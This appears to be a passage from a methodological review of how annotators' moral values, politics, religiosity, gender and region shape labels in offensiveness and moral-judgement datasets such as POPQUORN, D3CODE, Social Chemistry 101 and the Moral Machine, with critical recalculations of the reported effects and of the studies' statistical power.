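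### Which foundations mediate the regional differences?

In the mediation analysis, only care and purity had significant indirect effects. Regions differ much more in loyalty and authority than in care, but a mediator must also affect the ratings, and those two presumably had little connection with them. The indirect effects were tiny, at 0.034 rating points for care and 0.007 for purity. The paper reports one figure per foundation for all eight regions, so it is unclear which regions each figure compares. The effect for care is 9% of the largest regional gap.

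The figures also average regions with opposite trends. Higher care and purity scores went with higher ratings in most regions, especially the Arab countries, but with lower ratings in the Sinosphere. The researchers attribute this to the 176 Chinese participants, whose ratings were unusually low. Excluding them raised the indirect effects to 0.043 and 0.015.

The researchers also found that Perspective API's scores agreed slightly more with the ratings of people who scored high on care. Its scores for these comments were fairly high, so they may simply agree more with the ratings of anyone who rates high.

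### What do these results imply for one country?

This analysis tests whether values explain differences between regions. It does not include ideology or religiosity, and it uses gender only as a control. The coefficient of 0.14 for care is based on differences between people in the same country, averaged over all 21 countries. On the assumptions above, it is equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.11 between care scores and people's average ratings. A study would need around 600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small, and this sample included 173 Americans.

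If the same slopes held among Americans, care and purity would explain little of the group differences in earlier studies. American women score about a third of a standard deviation higher than men on care. That difference would raise their ratings by 0.03 points, far too little to detect in POPQUORN.

For religion, the calculation suggests that purity is not the main explanation. The most and least religious workers might differ by 1.5 points on purity, which at 0.05 per point would separate their ratings by about 0.075 points. The odds ratio of 1.84 that Kumar and colleagues found for toxicity is equivalent to about 0.45 points on the offensiveness scale, six times as much. Toxicity is not quite the same as offensiveness, and noise in the purity scores probably makes the slope too small, but these are unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. Care can't explain it either, because it hardly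 correlates with religiosity.

Care is still the better supported of the two foundations. It alone survives as a main effect in Maurer and colleagues' 2026 reanalysis.

### Six groups with similar values

In *D3CODE* (2024), the paper that presents the dataset, Davani, Díaz and colleagues ask whether people with similar values agree with each other more than people from the same region do. They grouped people by their values using K-means, which sorts people into a fixed number of clusters so that each person is close to their cluster's average profile, and settled on six clusters. Members of one cluster endorsed nearly everything in the questionnaire and came mostly from the Indian cultural sphere (India and Singapore), sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries. Members of the smallest cluster endorsed the least and came mostly from western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere.

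For each group, the researchers divided agreement among its members by their agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that the group has a distinct view. Six of the eight regions had ratios of at least 1.15, with sub-Saharan Africa (1.36) and North America (1.31) the highest. Only one of the six moral clusters reached 1.15, but its ratio of 1.46 was the highest of all. Its members cared little about purity and moderately about the other moral foundations. The other five clusters had ratios between 0.75 and 1.05, so sharing a moral profile usually did not make annotators noticeably more likely to agree about what is offensive.

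Region therefore predicted labels better than values did in this comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that values matter far more than geography. But the test put values at a disadvantage, because sorting people into six clusters discards much of the information in their scores, and some clusters may partly reflect how readily people agree with any statement.

People from the same region may also agree for reasons other than values, such as how well they know English slang. North Americans answered "I do not understand this message" for 6% of comments, compared with 2% for people in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. Perhaps North Americans were more willing to admit confusion while others guessed, since they seem unlikely to have understood English comments less well. Agreement was low in every group, never above 0.18.

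### Attitudes and politics among American workers

Hettiachchi and colleagues' study of misogynistic tweets is much smaller, but all 109 workers were in the United States, and it recorded both their attitudes and their group membership. Each worker marked 15 tweets as hate speech or not. In a second round, they sorted 15 others into five types of hate speech, such as threats and sexualised abuse, or marked them as not hate speech.

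The workers then completed questionnaires on personality, sexism and moral identity. Benevolent sexism is the belief that women need protection and should have stereotypically feminine virtues. Moral integrity is the desire to act consistently with one's moral principles. The table shows roughly how much of the variance in workers' tagging rates each trait explains, as estimated from the published test results.

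| Trait | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 7% | not significant |
| Political leaning | 6% | 13% |
| Benevolent sexism | 11% | 25% |
| Moral integrity | 14% | 38% |

These are shares of the variance between workers' totals, so the shares for single labels would be much smaller. Attitudes predicted tagging better than politics or gender, but the table shows only the two strongest attitude scales. Hostile sexism, meaning open antagonism towards women, explained less than 2% of the variance in either round. The researchers didn't put politics and attitudes in the same model, so the study can't show whether attitudes account for the effect of politics.

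Right-leaning workers tagged more tweets as hate speech than left-leaning workers (42% against 29% in the first round, and 68% against 45% in the second). Sap and colleagues found the opposite for anti-Black posts. Benevolent sexism could explain the right-leaning workers' higher rates if they feel more protective of women.

Careless clicking is another possible explanation. In the second round, five of the six options counted as hate speech, so a worker who clicked at random would have tagged about 83% of the tweets. Workers who tagged more tweets also tended to score lower on conscientiousness (a correlation of −0.48). The researchers removed nine workers who failed an attention check, but careless workers can pass such checks.

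The result for moral integrity is also puzzling. Workers with higher scores tagged more tweets and agreed less with the experts. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that matching the experts requires workers to suppress their own values, which people with strong moral integrity find harder. But in another part of the same questionnaire, workers who identified more closely with moral values agreed with the experts more. Hettiachchi and colleagues don't explain how they scored the integrity questions. If agreeing with those questions indicated low integrity and the scores weren't reversed, the finding would mean the opposite.

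Interviews with nine other workers support the idea that people suppress their values for pay. All did the work mainly for money, and most put the instructions first because a client can refuse to pay for work it dislikes. One said, "Do I think it's always hate speech? No, but uh, you follow the rules." Another said they would use their own definition of hate speech if a task didn't give one. Values may therefore predict labels less well when instructions are detailed and workers fear having their work rejected.

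### Accurate by whose standard?

Hettiachchi and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with labels that three of them had assigned. Two labelled the tweets independently, and the third, an expert on anti-discrimination and media law, reviewed the labels and made the final decisions.

| Political leaning | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 70.3% | 68.7% |
| Centre | 57.5% | 52.5% |
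| Right | 62.6% | 53.6% |

Some workers who disagreed with the experts had surely made mistakes, since a worker can miss an obvious threat. But whether a contemptuous remark is hate speech depends partly on values, and three researchers with different politics might have drawn the line elsewhere. The term "accuracy" suggests that every disagreement is a mistake, though the researchers acknowledge that expert labels are not the same as ground truth.

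The measure also favours workers who tag little, because the experts considered only 50 of the 140 tweets hateful. A worker who never tagged anything would score about 64%, better than the average centrist or right-leaning worker in either round. If right-leaning workers had placed their additional tags at random, those tags would account for a little under half of the accuracy gap with left-leaning workers. The rest of the gap comes from left-leaning workers making choices closer to the experts', either because they read more carefully or because they shared more of the experts' views.

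### Is morality independent of gender and age?

Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025), in *That is Unacceptable*, compared moral profiles with gender. Their 57 annotators were volunteers (students, activists and researchers), most of them Italian. They rated YouTube comments about six celebrities involved in controversies, from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable). These ratings are moral labels for the comments, not for what the celebrities did.

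The researchers used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to divide the annotators into two clusters. The 16 people in the smaller cluster scored higher on the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) than the other 41. The table shows differences between average ratings.

| Comments about | Binding cluster minus the others | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| J. K. Rowling | −0.06 | 0.10 |
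| Kanye West | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Lizzo | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| Halle Bailey | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Ellen DeGeneres | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Andrew Tate | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| All six | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The two clusters had the same overall average because their differences on individual celebrities cancelled out. Lo and colleagues infer that morality drives disagreement more than gender does. The table doesn't support this, because the average absolute gap per celebrity is 0.12 points both between the clusters and between women and men. The researchers relied on significance tests that treated nearly 12,000 labels from 57 people as independent, so the tests overstate the evidence for all these differences.

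The changes of direction are consistent with the theory, which predicts that the effect of values depends on the content. But it isn't obvious why people who endorse the binding foundations would be harsher on comments about DeGeneres, whom former employees accused of running a toxic workplace, and more lenient on comments about Tate, who faces accusations of sexual assault.

Lo and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the moral foundations and gender or age, and they describe morality as an independent source of disagreement. Their sample of 57 people is too small to show that independence. A study of that size would fail to detect the usual correlation of about 0.17 between gender and care roughly three times in four. All but three annotators belonged to the two youngest generations, so the study provides very little evidence about age.

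### Does an attitude scale just repeat the label?

Scales that resemble the labelling task can predict labels much better than general moral values do. Sap and colleagues' scale of racist beliefs had a correlation of −0.57 with workers' average ratings of anti-Black posts, while the correlation between care and average offensiveness ratings in D3CODE was perhaps 0.11. But the racism scale overlaps heavily with the posts, whereas the care questions, such as whether "everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard", are remote from the task.

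This overlap is a serious objection to treating these scales as explanations. Asking workers whether they find racist posts offensive would predict their labels very well, but it wouldn't explain why they label as they do. The overlap also undermines mediation analysis. If the mediator is nearly a copy of the label, controlling for it will remove most of any group's effect, whatever the cause of that effect. Conservatism's effect nearly disappears when racist beliefs are held constant, so this is only weak evidence about how politics influences labels.

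A scale doesn't always predict labels well when its questions resemble the labelled content. Hostile sexism, for example, is close in content to misogynistic tweets but barely predicted who would tag them. A scale is also more informative if it predicts labels for content that its questions don't mention, as traditionalism did for anti-Black posts. Researchers could also give workers the questionnaire weeks before the labelling task, so that the texts can't influence their answers.

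A scale that nearly restates the labeling question can still be useful for choosing annotators, because the team needs only a good prediction. A team might want its annotators to cover the range of reactions to anti-Black posts. If it divides workers into two equal groups by their score for racist beliefs, Sap and colleagues' correlation implies that the groups' average ratings will differ by about 0.9 standard deviations. The difference would be 0.7 if the team divided them by politics, and less than 0.2 if it used a trait with a correlation of 0.11. The racist beliefs scale separates the groups most, but a single question about politics achieves most of the same separation.

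A few trial labels would probably predict an annotator's later labels better than any of these measures, because they are the most similar to what is being predicted. Questionnaires are most useful before anyone has labelled anything, but at that stage workers who need the money may give whatever answers they think will get them hired.

How useful a good predictor is also depends on what the team wants to select for. Davani and colleagues say they are not proposing to recruit annotators according to their moral values. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that their findings could help teams select workers who will agree with experts, but they also recommend recruiting diverse crowds and warn against selecting on demographics without evidence. Political leaning was one predictor of this agreement in their study. A team that selected on it could end up with annotators who share its own politics,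 and the annotators' measured accuracy would rise even if their labels were no better.

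## What happens when the task is moral judgement itself?

In theory, politics and religion should matter more for judgements of right and wrong than for ratings of offensiveness. Religious and conservative Americans differ from other Americans most in how much they value purity and authority, and whether a wedding guest may stay seated during a prayer involves both. But there is much less evidence on moral judgements than on offensiveness ratings. Most of the large moral datasets either asked annotators for something other than their own verdict or recorded too little about them.

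### Eight traits and 400 rules of thumb

Social Chemistry 101 is a partial exception. Forbes and colleagues took 104,000 short descriptions of situations from Reddit, an advice column and a collection of stories, and had workers write rules of thumb about them. Workers then split each rule into an action and a judgement. In "It is rude to run a blender at 5am", the action is "run a blender at 5am" and the judgement is "it is rude". The workers also answered about a dozen questions on each rule, such as how many people would agree with it.

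Only 137 workers passed the vetting and took part. Of these, 55% were women, 89% were white, 7% were Black, and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. The published profile also covers age, education, class, marital status and household, but not religion.

To see whether these traits affected the labels, Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules, giving about 20,000 answers to each question. They regressed the answers on eight traits and controlled for the rule or action, so that workers who happened to see harsher rules would not appear harsher themselves. A dash in the table marks a coefficient that was not significant. Age and social class had no significant coefficients.

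| Worker's trait | How many agree with the rule | How many agree with the judgement of the action | Cultural pressure | Social judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.070 | 0.104 | – | – |
| Living in a more urban area | 0.065 | 0.085 | – | – |
| Larger household | 0.059 | 0.080 | – | – |
| State votes Democratic | 0.052 | 0.075 | 0.023 | – |
| More education | 0.022 | 0.037 | – | 0.025 |
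| Higher income | −0.027 | – | – | – |

The coefficients are standardised, and women and men are about two standard deviations apart on a gender variable. If the researchers standardised the labels as well as the traits, women's estimates of agreement with a judgement were about 0.2 standard deviations higher than men's. This gap is small and accounts for about 1% of the variance in labels.

The appendix's text and table conflict on social judgement, the label for how good or bad the action is. According to the text, women and younger workers chose more favourable labels, but the table shows a significant coefficient only for education. The text also links income to higher estimates of agreement, while the table links it to lower ones. It is therefore unclear from this dataset whether gender affects the social judgement label.

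### Whose opinion do these labels record?

Even a clear answer would be weak evidence about workers' morals, because for this label they recorded the judgement expressed in the rule. Differences between their labels therefore mostly reflect how they read words like "rude".

The agreement questions are harder to interpret. Workers estimated what portion of people would agree with a rule, choosing from five options that ran from under 1% to over 90%. The example for the middle option was "It's okay to have an abortion". Forbes and colleagues also intended workers to use the question to register their own disagreement with a rule. A worker who rejects a rule that wedding guests should kneel might choose a low figure because she thinks most people reject it, or because she does. The gender coefficient could therefore reflect differences in workers' own views or in their estimates of other people's.

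The coefficients also don't show who is stricter. A high estimate raises the same coefficient whether the statement is lenient ("it is OK to want to take revenge") or strict ("it is unacceptable to injure a person"). Women may have been more confident that people share moral rules of every kind, or they may just have used the top of the scale more.

The measure of politics is also a problem because it is only the voting record of the worker's state. A conservative in a state that always votes Democratic gets the most Democratic score. If the state's record correlates 0.2 with workers' own ideology and matters only as a stand-in for it, the coefficient of 0.075 implies an effect of about 0.38 (0.075/0.2) for ideology itself. That would be nearly four times the gender coefficient and much larger than moral foundations theory predicts. It is more plausible that the state matters in its own right,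 because people who must guess what others think probably start with the people around them.

The question about cultural pressure came closer to workers' own experience. Workers reported how much pressure they, or people they know, feel about an action, and were told to go by their own feelings. Gender had no significant effect on their answers, and the state's politics had a very small one. However, people can feel pressure to do something without thinking it right. For example, an atheist at a church wedding may feel strong pressure to kneel but think that nobody should have to.

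Workers' values had more room to influence the dataset earlier, when they wrote the rules. In one situation, someone wants to uninvite a friend from their wedding for insulting the marriage. One rule written for it says that people who pay for a celebration may invite whoever they want, and another says that withdrawing an invitation is tacky. A model learns quite different things from these two rules. But the analysis of traits covers only the labels, so it can't show whether women and men, or liberals and conservatives, tend to write different rules. At most 137 people wrote the 292,000 rules, an average of more than 2,000 each, which is enough for one person's habits to affect the dataset.

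### Could the coefficients be due to chance?

All the coefficients in the table remained significant after correction for the number of tests. But the model description doesn't mention a random intercept for workers, so the significance tests may have the same flaw as those in the original analysis of POPQUORN.

The size of the problem depends on how the team distributed the 400 rules, which the paper doesn't specify. If the same 50 workers labelled all of them, and the labels vary as in the invented dataset, the standard error would be about 0.055. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0 to 0.21 for gender and from −0.03 to 0.18 for politics. If the team spread the work evenly over all 137 workers, the standard error would be about 0.033. Both intervals would then exclude zero, but neither coefficient would remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

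Household size has a coefficient of 0.080, larger than the one for politics, although no theory in this field predicts that people in large households will expect more agreement about morals. Perhaps living with others teaches people something about consensus. But a few workers with large families may have happened to choose high figures, and if so, the coefficients for gender and politics could have arisen in the same way.

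### The Moral Integrity Corpus, ETHICS and Delphi

The Moral Integrity Corpus has better information about its annotators, since Ziems and colleagues recorded the political leaning and moral foundations of their 186 workers. The workers also rated how serious it would be to break each rule, which is much closer to a personal moral verdict than anything in Social Chemistry 101. Researchers could use these ratings to test whether conservatives treat breaches of authority or purity as more serious than liberals do, and whether moral foundation scores account for any difference.

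ETHICS doesn't record its annotators' politics, religiosity or gender, so it can't be used to test their effect on moral labels. Hendrycks and colleagues' filter for high agreement would have hidden most of that effect anyway.

Machidon and colleagues used a pool of five annotators with a broadly Central European background to relabel ETHICS items. They chose not to profile the annotators' religion or politics, and say this was to protect them. That is reasonable for such a small group, since a few facts about religion, age and politics could identify someone. Five profiles would also have been too few to estimate the effect of a trait.

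Models trained on several datasets inherit the gaps in what those datasets record about their annotators. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, a model that judges everyday acts such as ignoring a friend's phone call. Its training data combined existing datasets, including Social Chemistry 101 and ETHICS. If the 137 workers behind Social Chemistry 101 had unusual views about family obligations, Delphi could have learned them, and nobody could trace them to a trait that the original team never recorded.

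### Which foundation does a text express?

Several moral foundations datasets have the opposite problem, with detailed profiles of very few annotators. Labelling moral foundations also leaves less room for annotators' personal values than giving a moral verdict does.

For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), Trager, Ziabari and colleagues collected 16,123 Reddit comments about American politics, French politics and everyday life. They trained 27 undergraduates for two months to identify care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. They then chose five to do most of the labelling, partly because those five agreed well with the others.

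Trager and colleagues recorded each annotator's gender, religious affiliation, political ideology and MFQ-2 scores, and share them on request. The annotators were mostly liberal and came from wealthier families than the average American. The researchers think ideology probably has a substantial effect on how people label expressions of justice and respect in political texts. They encourage others to investigate this but don't test it themselves.

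Five annotators are too few to test whether ideology predicts a tendency to use a label. The correlation would have to be at least 0.88 to reach significance. With all 27 students, 0.38 would be enough, but that is still far larger than anyone should expect. The selection makes the problem worse, because a conservative student who consistently saw purity where the others didn't would have had low agreement with them and so less chance of being one of the five.

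A later dataset, *MFTCXplain* (Trager, Vargas and colleagues, 2025), has even fewer annotators for each text. It contains 3,000 tweets in English, Italian, Persian and Portuguese, labelled for hate speech and moral foundations. Annotators also highlighted the words that justified each foundation label. The team collected psychological and cultural profiles of the annotators to help others look for bias, but each language had only one annotator, except Portuguese, which had two.

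The effect of an annotator's traits therefore can't be separated from the effects of the language and the tweets the team chose for it. For example, tweets labelled as harm contain about 41% of the words in the English part of the dataset and 6% of those in the Portuguese part. The English annotator may have been more sensitive to harm, or the difference may come from the topic. Most of the Portuguese tweets date from the resignation of a Brazilian justice minister, which people are likely to discuss in terms of loyalty and betrayal.

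### Stable tendencies without known causes

The older Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus has 35,108 tweets and 23 trained annotators. Most of them labelled thousands of tweets, which is enough to measure how individuals differ, even without knowing why. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) trained three versions of a model to predict whether a given annotator would label a tweet as upholding a moral foundation, violating it or neither.

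The first version of the model used only the tweet. The second also learned each annotator's tendency to use each of the three labels, which resembles the annotator effect in a regression. The third let the annotator's identity change how the model used the features of the text, so it could also capture annotator-by-item interaction. The table shows the first version's F1 score and how many points the later versions added. F1 combines the share of a label's cases that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that label that are correct. The maximum is 100, and rare labels count as much as common ones.

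| Foundation | Score from tweet only | Gain from annotator's label tendencies | Further gain from annotator's reactions to the text | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 67.4 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 2.2 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 14.0 |
| Purity | 56.3 | 6.4 | 10.2 | 16.6 |
| Average | 62.6 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 10.2 |

The model made these gains on tweets it had not seen in training, so a good part of the disagreement is predictable and can't be carelessness. More than half of the average gain came from the third version, which suggests that an analysis that looks only for generally strict or lenient annotators will miss much of what distinguishes them, even when they are trained and have a manual.

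The tendencies also varied by foundation. Two annotators who had labelled similar tweets both favoured "harm" over "care", but one used the positive fairness label less than average and the other used it more. A single trait that made people see more morality everywhere would not produce this pattern.

Ren and colleagues point out that the gains were larger for the binding foundations, on which people differ more, than for care and fairness. One would expect this if annotators' politics influenced their labels. But the pattern depends on authority and purity, since the gain for loyalty (7.9 points) was almost the same as for care (7.7). Authority and purity also had the lowest scores to begin with, so they had more room to improve.

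The corpus's creators surveyed the annotators on demographics, political ideology and moral foundations, but Ren and colleagues had no access to the answers. They also found that groups of annotators had labelled sets of tweets with little or no overlap, so an annotator's apparent tendency could partly reflect the topics she worked on. Even with the survey answers, only correlations of about 0.41 or more would be detectable with 23 annotators.

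Falk and Lapesa used textual features such as complexity, emotional tone and irony to predict how much annotators disagreed about each item. These features explained 18% of the variation in disagreement between items in the Twitter corpus, 10% in the Reddit corpus and 3% in a dataset of arguments labelled with human values. The rest can't all be attributed to the annotators. It may include effects of their politics and religion, but it also includes effects of textual features that Falk and Lapesa didn't measure. The measure of disagreement is also noisy, because most items had only three or four labels.

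### Who is in the wrong, according to Reddit?

On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, users describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and commenters give their moral verdicts. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2025) used 212,000 of these verdicts, made by 13,000 commenters on 21,000 posts. It tested whether a model predicts a commenter's verdict better when it is also given what that person has revealed about themselves in other comments on the forum.

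Search patterns sorted these comments into four categories: demographics, attitudes, experiences and relationships. For each verdict, the model received up to five of the commenter's comments, usually from one category and chosen for their similarity to the post.

| What the model saw about the commenter | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.0% | 56.0 |
| Demographic comments | 67.4% | 58.6 |
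| Comments stating attitudes | 66.1% | 57.4 |
| Comments about experiences | 66.7% | 56.1 |
| Comments about relationships | 67.8% | 56.0 |
| Five random comments | 67.1% | 58.1 |
| Five similar comments of any kind | 71.4% | 62.6 |

Henderson and colleagues conclude that demographics are the most useful type of disclosure, but demographics were hardly more useful than five random comments. About 70% of all verdicts favoured the poster, so always predicting "not at fault" would have been more accurate than the model that used demographics. Only the model with five similar comments of any kind was more accurate than always predicting "not at fault", and only slightly.

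The demographic category is also a poor measure of gender because it combines gender with age and a broad group of identity statements, such as being happily married or cooking vegan food. The model most often received comments from that broad group. Political opinions mostly fall under attitudes, where the search patterns matched phrases such as "I think". Those patterns also matched remarks like "I think thats a good plan", and 17 of the 100 attitude comments that the researchers checked by hand were not clean disclosures. Religion had no category of its own. The study therefore can't show that gender, politics or religion has little influence on verdicts.

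The success of similar comments supports the idea that a few trial labels predict an annotator's later labels better than a questionnaire does. Someone's comment on another quarrel about wedding invitations often gives their view of who was in the wrong, which is very close to what the model must predict. The comment may also contain a relevant personal fact, but three quarters of the similar comments matched none of the four categories.

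Unlike paid annotators, commenters choose which posts to answer and can read other people's verdicts first. A religious commenter might skip a post about premarital sex that a paid worker would have to judge. If so, differences between groups could be smaller or larger on the forum than in an annotation task.

### Similar choices from 550 raters

Another dataset, whose raters' demographics are known, appears to show that demographics hardly matter. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 short dilemmas with the help of a language model. In one, a colleague is spreading lies about the narrator, who must decide whether to confront him immediately or let it go. For each dilemma, ten raters from a pool of 550, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, judged which action was preferable.

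In every dilemma, one action displayed more of a psychological trait than the other. The table shows how often raters preferred that action.

| Trait displayed by the action | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% |
| Emotion regulation | 47% | 48% |
| Empathy | 41% | 43% |
| Impulsiveness | 42% | 42% |

Differences by nationality and age were small too. The largest difference between the main groups was on empathy: raters under 35 made the empathetic choice 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% in the older groups. There were enough ratings to make a general gender gap of more than about five percentage points on empathy unlikely. Women scored higher on care on average, but this did not lead them to recommend the empathetic action more often.

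Taubenfeld and colleagues describe this as "a degree of cross-demographics stability", which fits the averages but not necessarily the individual dilemmas. They designed some dilemmas to favour the action that displayed the trait and others to favour the alternative. Women could recommend more empathy than men towards a friend and less towards a demanding boss, and the differences would cancel out in the average. Comparing women's and men's answers to each type of dilemma could reveal this, but the published breakdown gives only averages.

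The raters were also answering a practical question. Hiding one's fear from a worried team may be wise without being morally right, and few people would call it wrong either to hide the fear or to show it. The published breakdown leaves out politics and religion, which are more likely than gender to affect moral judgement.

### Half a million people and a runaway car

For "The Moral Machine experiment" (2018), Awad and colleagues built a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including whether the possible victims were human or animal, young or old, and male or female. Nearly half a million visitors also completed an optional survey about their age, education, gender, income, and political and religious views.

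When Awad and colleagues included all six traits in a regression, none had a sizeable effect on any of the nine preferences. Gender and religiosity had the most noticeable effects. No trait divided people into groups with opposite preferences. Men and women both tended to spare female characters, for example, but the tendency was stronger among women.

The study measured each preference separately, so opposite effects on different kinds of dilemma could not cancel out as they could in Taubenfeld and colleagues' averages. It is therefore the best evidence in this group that the traits have small effects on moral choices. However, visitors came from all over the world, and the effect of being religious or conservative may differ between countries. The dilemmas also concern who should die, and nearly everyone prefers saving more lives to fewer. They contain little about prayer, sex, obedience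 or family loyalty, where religious and secular Americans disagree more.

### Which datasets could settle the question?

A good test needs data on each person's own verdicts, politics, religiosity and gender, and enough people from one country. The table compares the main datasets.

| Dataset | What people judged | Number of people | Relevant traits recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | The rule's verdict and how many would agree | 137 | Gender, state's voting record |
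| Moral Integrity Corpus | Rules for chatbot replies, including severity of breaking them | 186 | Political leaning, moral foundations |
| ETHICS | Whether acts are wrong, among other tasks | – | None |
| Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus | Foundation expressed | 5 main annotators | Gender, ideology, religious affiliation, MFQ-2 |
| Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus | Foundation expressed | 23 | Demographics, ideology, moral foundations |
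| r/AmItheAsshole verdicts | Whether the poster was at fault | 13,000 | Only what people disclosed |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues' dilemmas | Preferable action | 550 | Gender |
| Moral Machine | Whom to spare | Nearly 500,000 with survey answers | Gender, political and religious views |

The Moral Integrity Corpus is the best candidate for testing whether politics predicts moral labels. If ideology explains about 1.4% of the variance in ratings of an item like the wedding, as moral foundations theory predicts, a study with 50 shared items per worker would need about 90 workers for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The corpus has twice that many, but its workers didn't all rate the same items, which makes the test less sensitive. It is too small to detect the much weaker effect that the theory predicts for gender. The Moral Machine data could support a separate analysis of Americans, but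 only for dilemmas about life and death.

None of these datasets combines everyday moral verdicts with a measure of religiosity, the trait for which theory predicts the largest effect. Collecting such data would not be difficult. On the same assumptions, about 45 workers would be enough to detect the 2.7% of variance predicted for religiosity. To test politics as well, a team could ask 100 Americans about both traits and have each of them judge the same 50 everyday acts. That would take 5,000 verdicts, a quarter of the number of answers Forbes and colleagues collected for a single question in their analysis of workers' traits.

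## How much label variance do these traits explain within one country?

All the recorded traits together usually explain a few percent of the variance in labels. Hu and Collier made the widest comparison, fitting the same kind of model to ten datasets of subjective labels. They report that traits explained between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variance, but their table also includes a value of 0.5% for the social acceptability ratings that Santy and colleagues collected from volunteers in 87 countries, so the range should start at 0.5%.

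These are the results for five sets of labels whose annotators were all or mostly in the United States:

| Dataset and label | Traits (marginal R²) | Traits and texts (conditional R²) | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues, toxicity | 4.5% | 61.1% | 38.9% |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 2.9% | 31.9% | 68.1% |
| POPQUORN, politeness | 1.4% | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| Kumar and colleagues, toxicity | 10.6% | 34.9% | 65.1% |
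| Social Chemistry 101, social acceptability | 9.7% | 43.2% | 56.8% |

Differences between texts explained far more of the variance in labels than annotators' traits did, from 24% in Kumar and colleagues' data to 57% in Sap and colleagues'. The unexplained variance is also large and includes stable differences between annotators as well as noise.

Volunteers from 87 countries produced the lowest marginal R², although people from so many places would be expected to differ more than Americans do. Hu and Collier note that much of the information about these volunteers is missing, so the low value may mean either that traits have little effect on the labels or that the relevant traits weren't recorded.

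Each percentage covers all the traits in the model, including age, race and education. Ideology, religiosity and gender can't explain more than the total for a model that includes them, at least as average shifts. But of the five sets in the table, only Kumar and colleagues' has a measure of religiosity, so the 2.9% for POPQUORN doesn't limit what religion would explain there.

### What does each trait add?

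Hu and Collier also removed one trait at a time and recorded how far R² fell, which gives each trait's part R². They seem to have done this on samples of 600 labels per dataset. A dash means the trait was not in the model.

| Trait removed | Sap and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues | POPQUORN, politeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Politics | 0.5% | 1.8% | – |
| Importance of religion | – | 1.3% | – |
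| Race | 0.7% | 2.4% | 0.4% |

Such small samples exaggerate these values. In the 600 labels from Kumar and colleagues' data, all traits together explained 20% of the variance, almost twice the 10.6% in the full dataset. Nearly every label in that sample probably came from a different worker, so an irrelevant trait with four answer categories would explain about 3/599, or 0.5%, by chance. Gender explained 0.4%, which is no more than chance would produce. Politics and religion each explained about 1 percentage point more than chance would, with a wide margin of error.

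Politics also ranks above religion in this sample, whereas Kumar and colleagues found a large effect of religion and almost none of politics. Their regression used far more labels, so its ranking deserves more trust. Because the two traits overlap, they explain more together than their separate values suggest.

### Why are votes so much easier to predict?

For comparison, Hu and Collier found that traits explained 71.9% of the variance in how 2,728 Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

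Part of the contrast arises because everyone in the survey answered the same question, so all the variance lies between people, whereas much of the variance in labels lies between texts. But removing the variance between texts would raise the traits' share only to 4% for offensiveness in POPQUORN, 14% for Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings and 15% for Social Chemistry 101, all still far below the survey's 72%.

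Hu and Collier suggest that political polarisation has made votes predictable, while whether a tweet is hateful is more open to personal interpretation. The choice of traits probably matters too, since the survey recorded attitudes and behaviour closely tied to voting.

Traits also predicted answers to other questions in the same survey, including some on contested moral issues. Among 600 respondents, they explained 33% of the variance in positions on same-sex marriage and 24% in positions on adoption by gay and lesbian couples. The small sample inflates these figures somewhat, but they are still much higher than any of those for offensiveness. An annotation item about a gay couple adopting a child might divide workers as the survey question did, but an average over thousands of miscellaneous texts would not show this if traits hardly matter for most of them.

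### How far can the two highest values be trusted?

The 10.6% for Kumar and colleagues' data is unlikely to be due to chance. With 17,280 workers, even 50 irrelevant trait categories would explain only 0.3% of the differences between workers. But besides ideology, religiosity and gender, the model includes workers' opinions about technology and about whether toxic comments are a problem, and whether they visit social networks, video sites, news sites and forums. Religious importance explained about 2% of the variance in the earlier calculation, so most of the 10.6% must come from other variables.

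The 9.7% for Social Chemistry 101 is more doubtful because at most 137 workers produced these labels. If the model turned their answers about themselves into 40 categories, those categories would explain 40/136, or 29%, of the variance between workers' averages by chance, even if none of them influenced the labels. The standard correction for this would reduce the 9.7% to about 7.5% if stable differences between workers make up 15% of label variance, and to about 3.3% if they make up 25%.

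Forbes and colleagues' own analysis gives another reason for doubt. Hu and Collier appear to have used the label for how good or bad an action is. For that label, Forbes and colleagues found only one significant trait, education, and its standardised coefficient of 0.025 explains less than 0.1% of the variance. Even on the question where traits mattered most, how many people agree with the judgement of an action, the significant coefficients together explain only about 3% of the variance.

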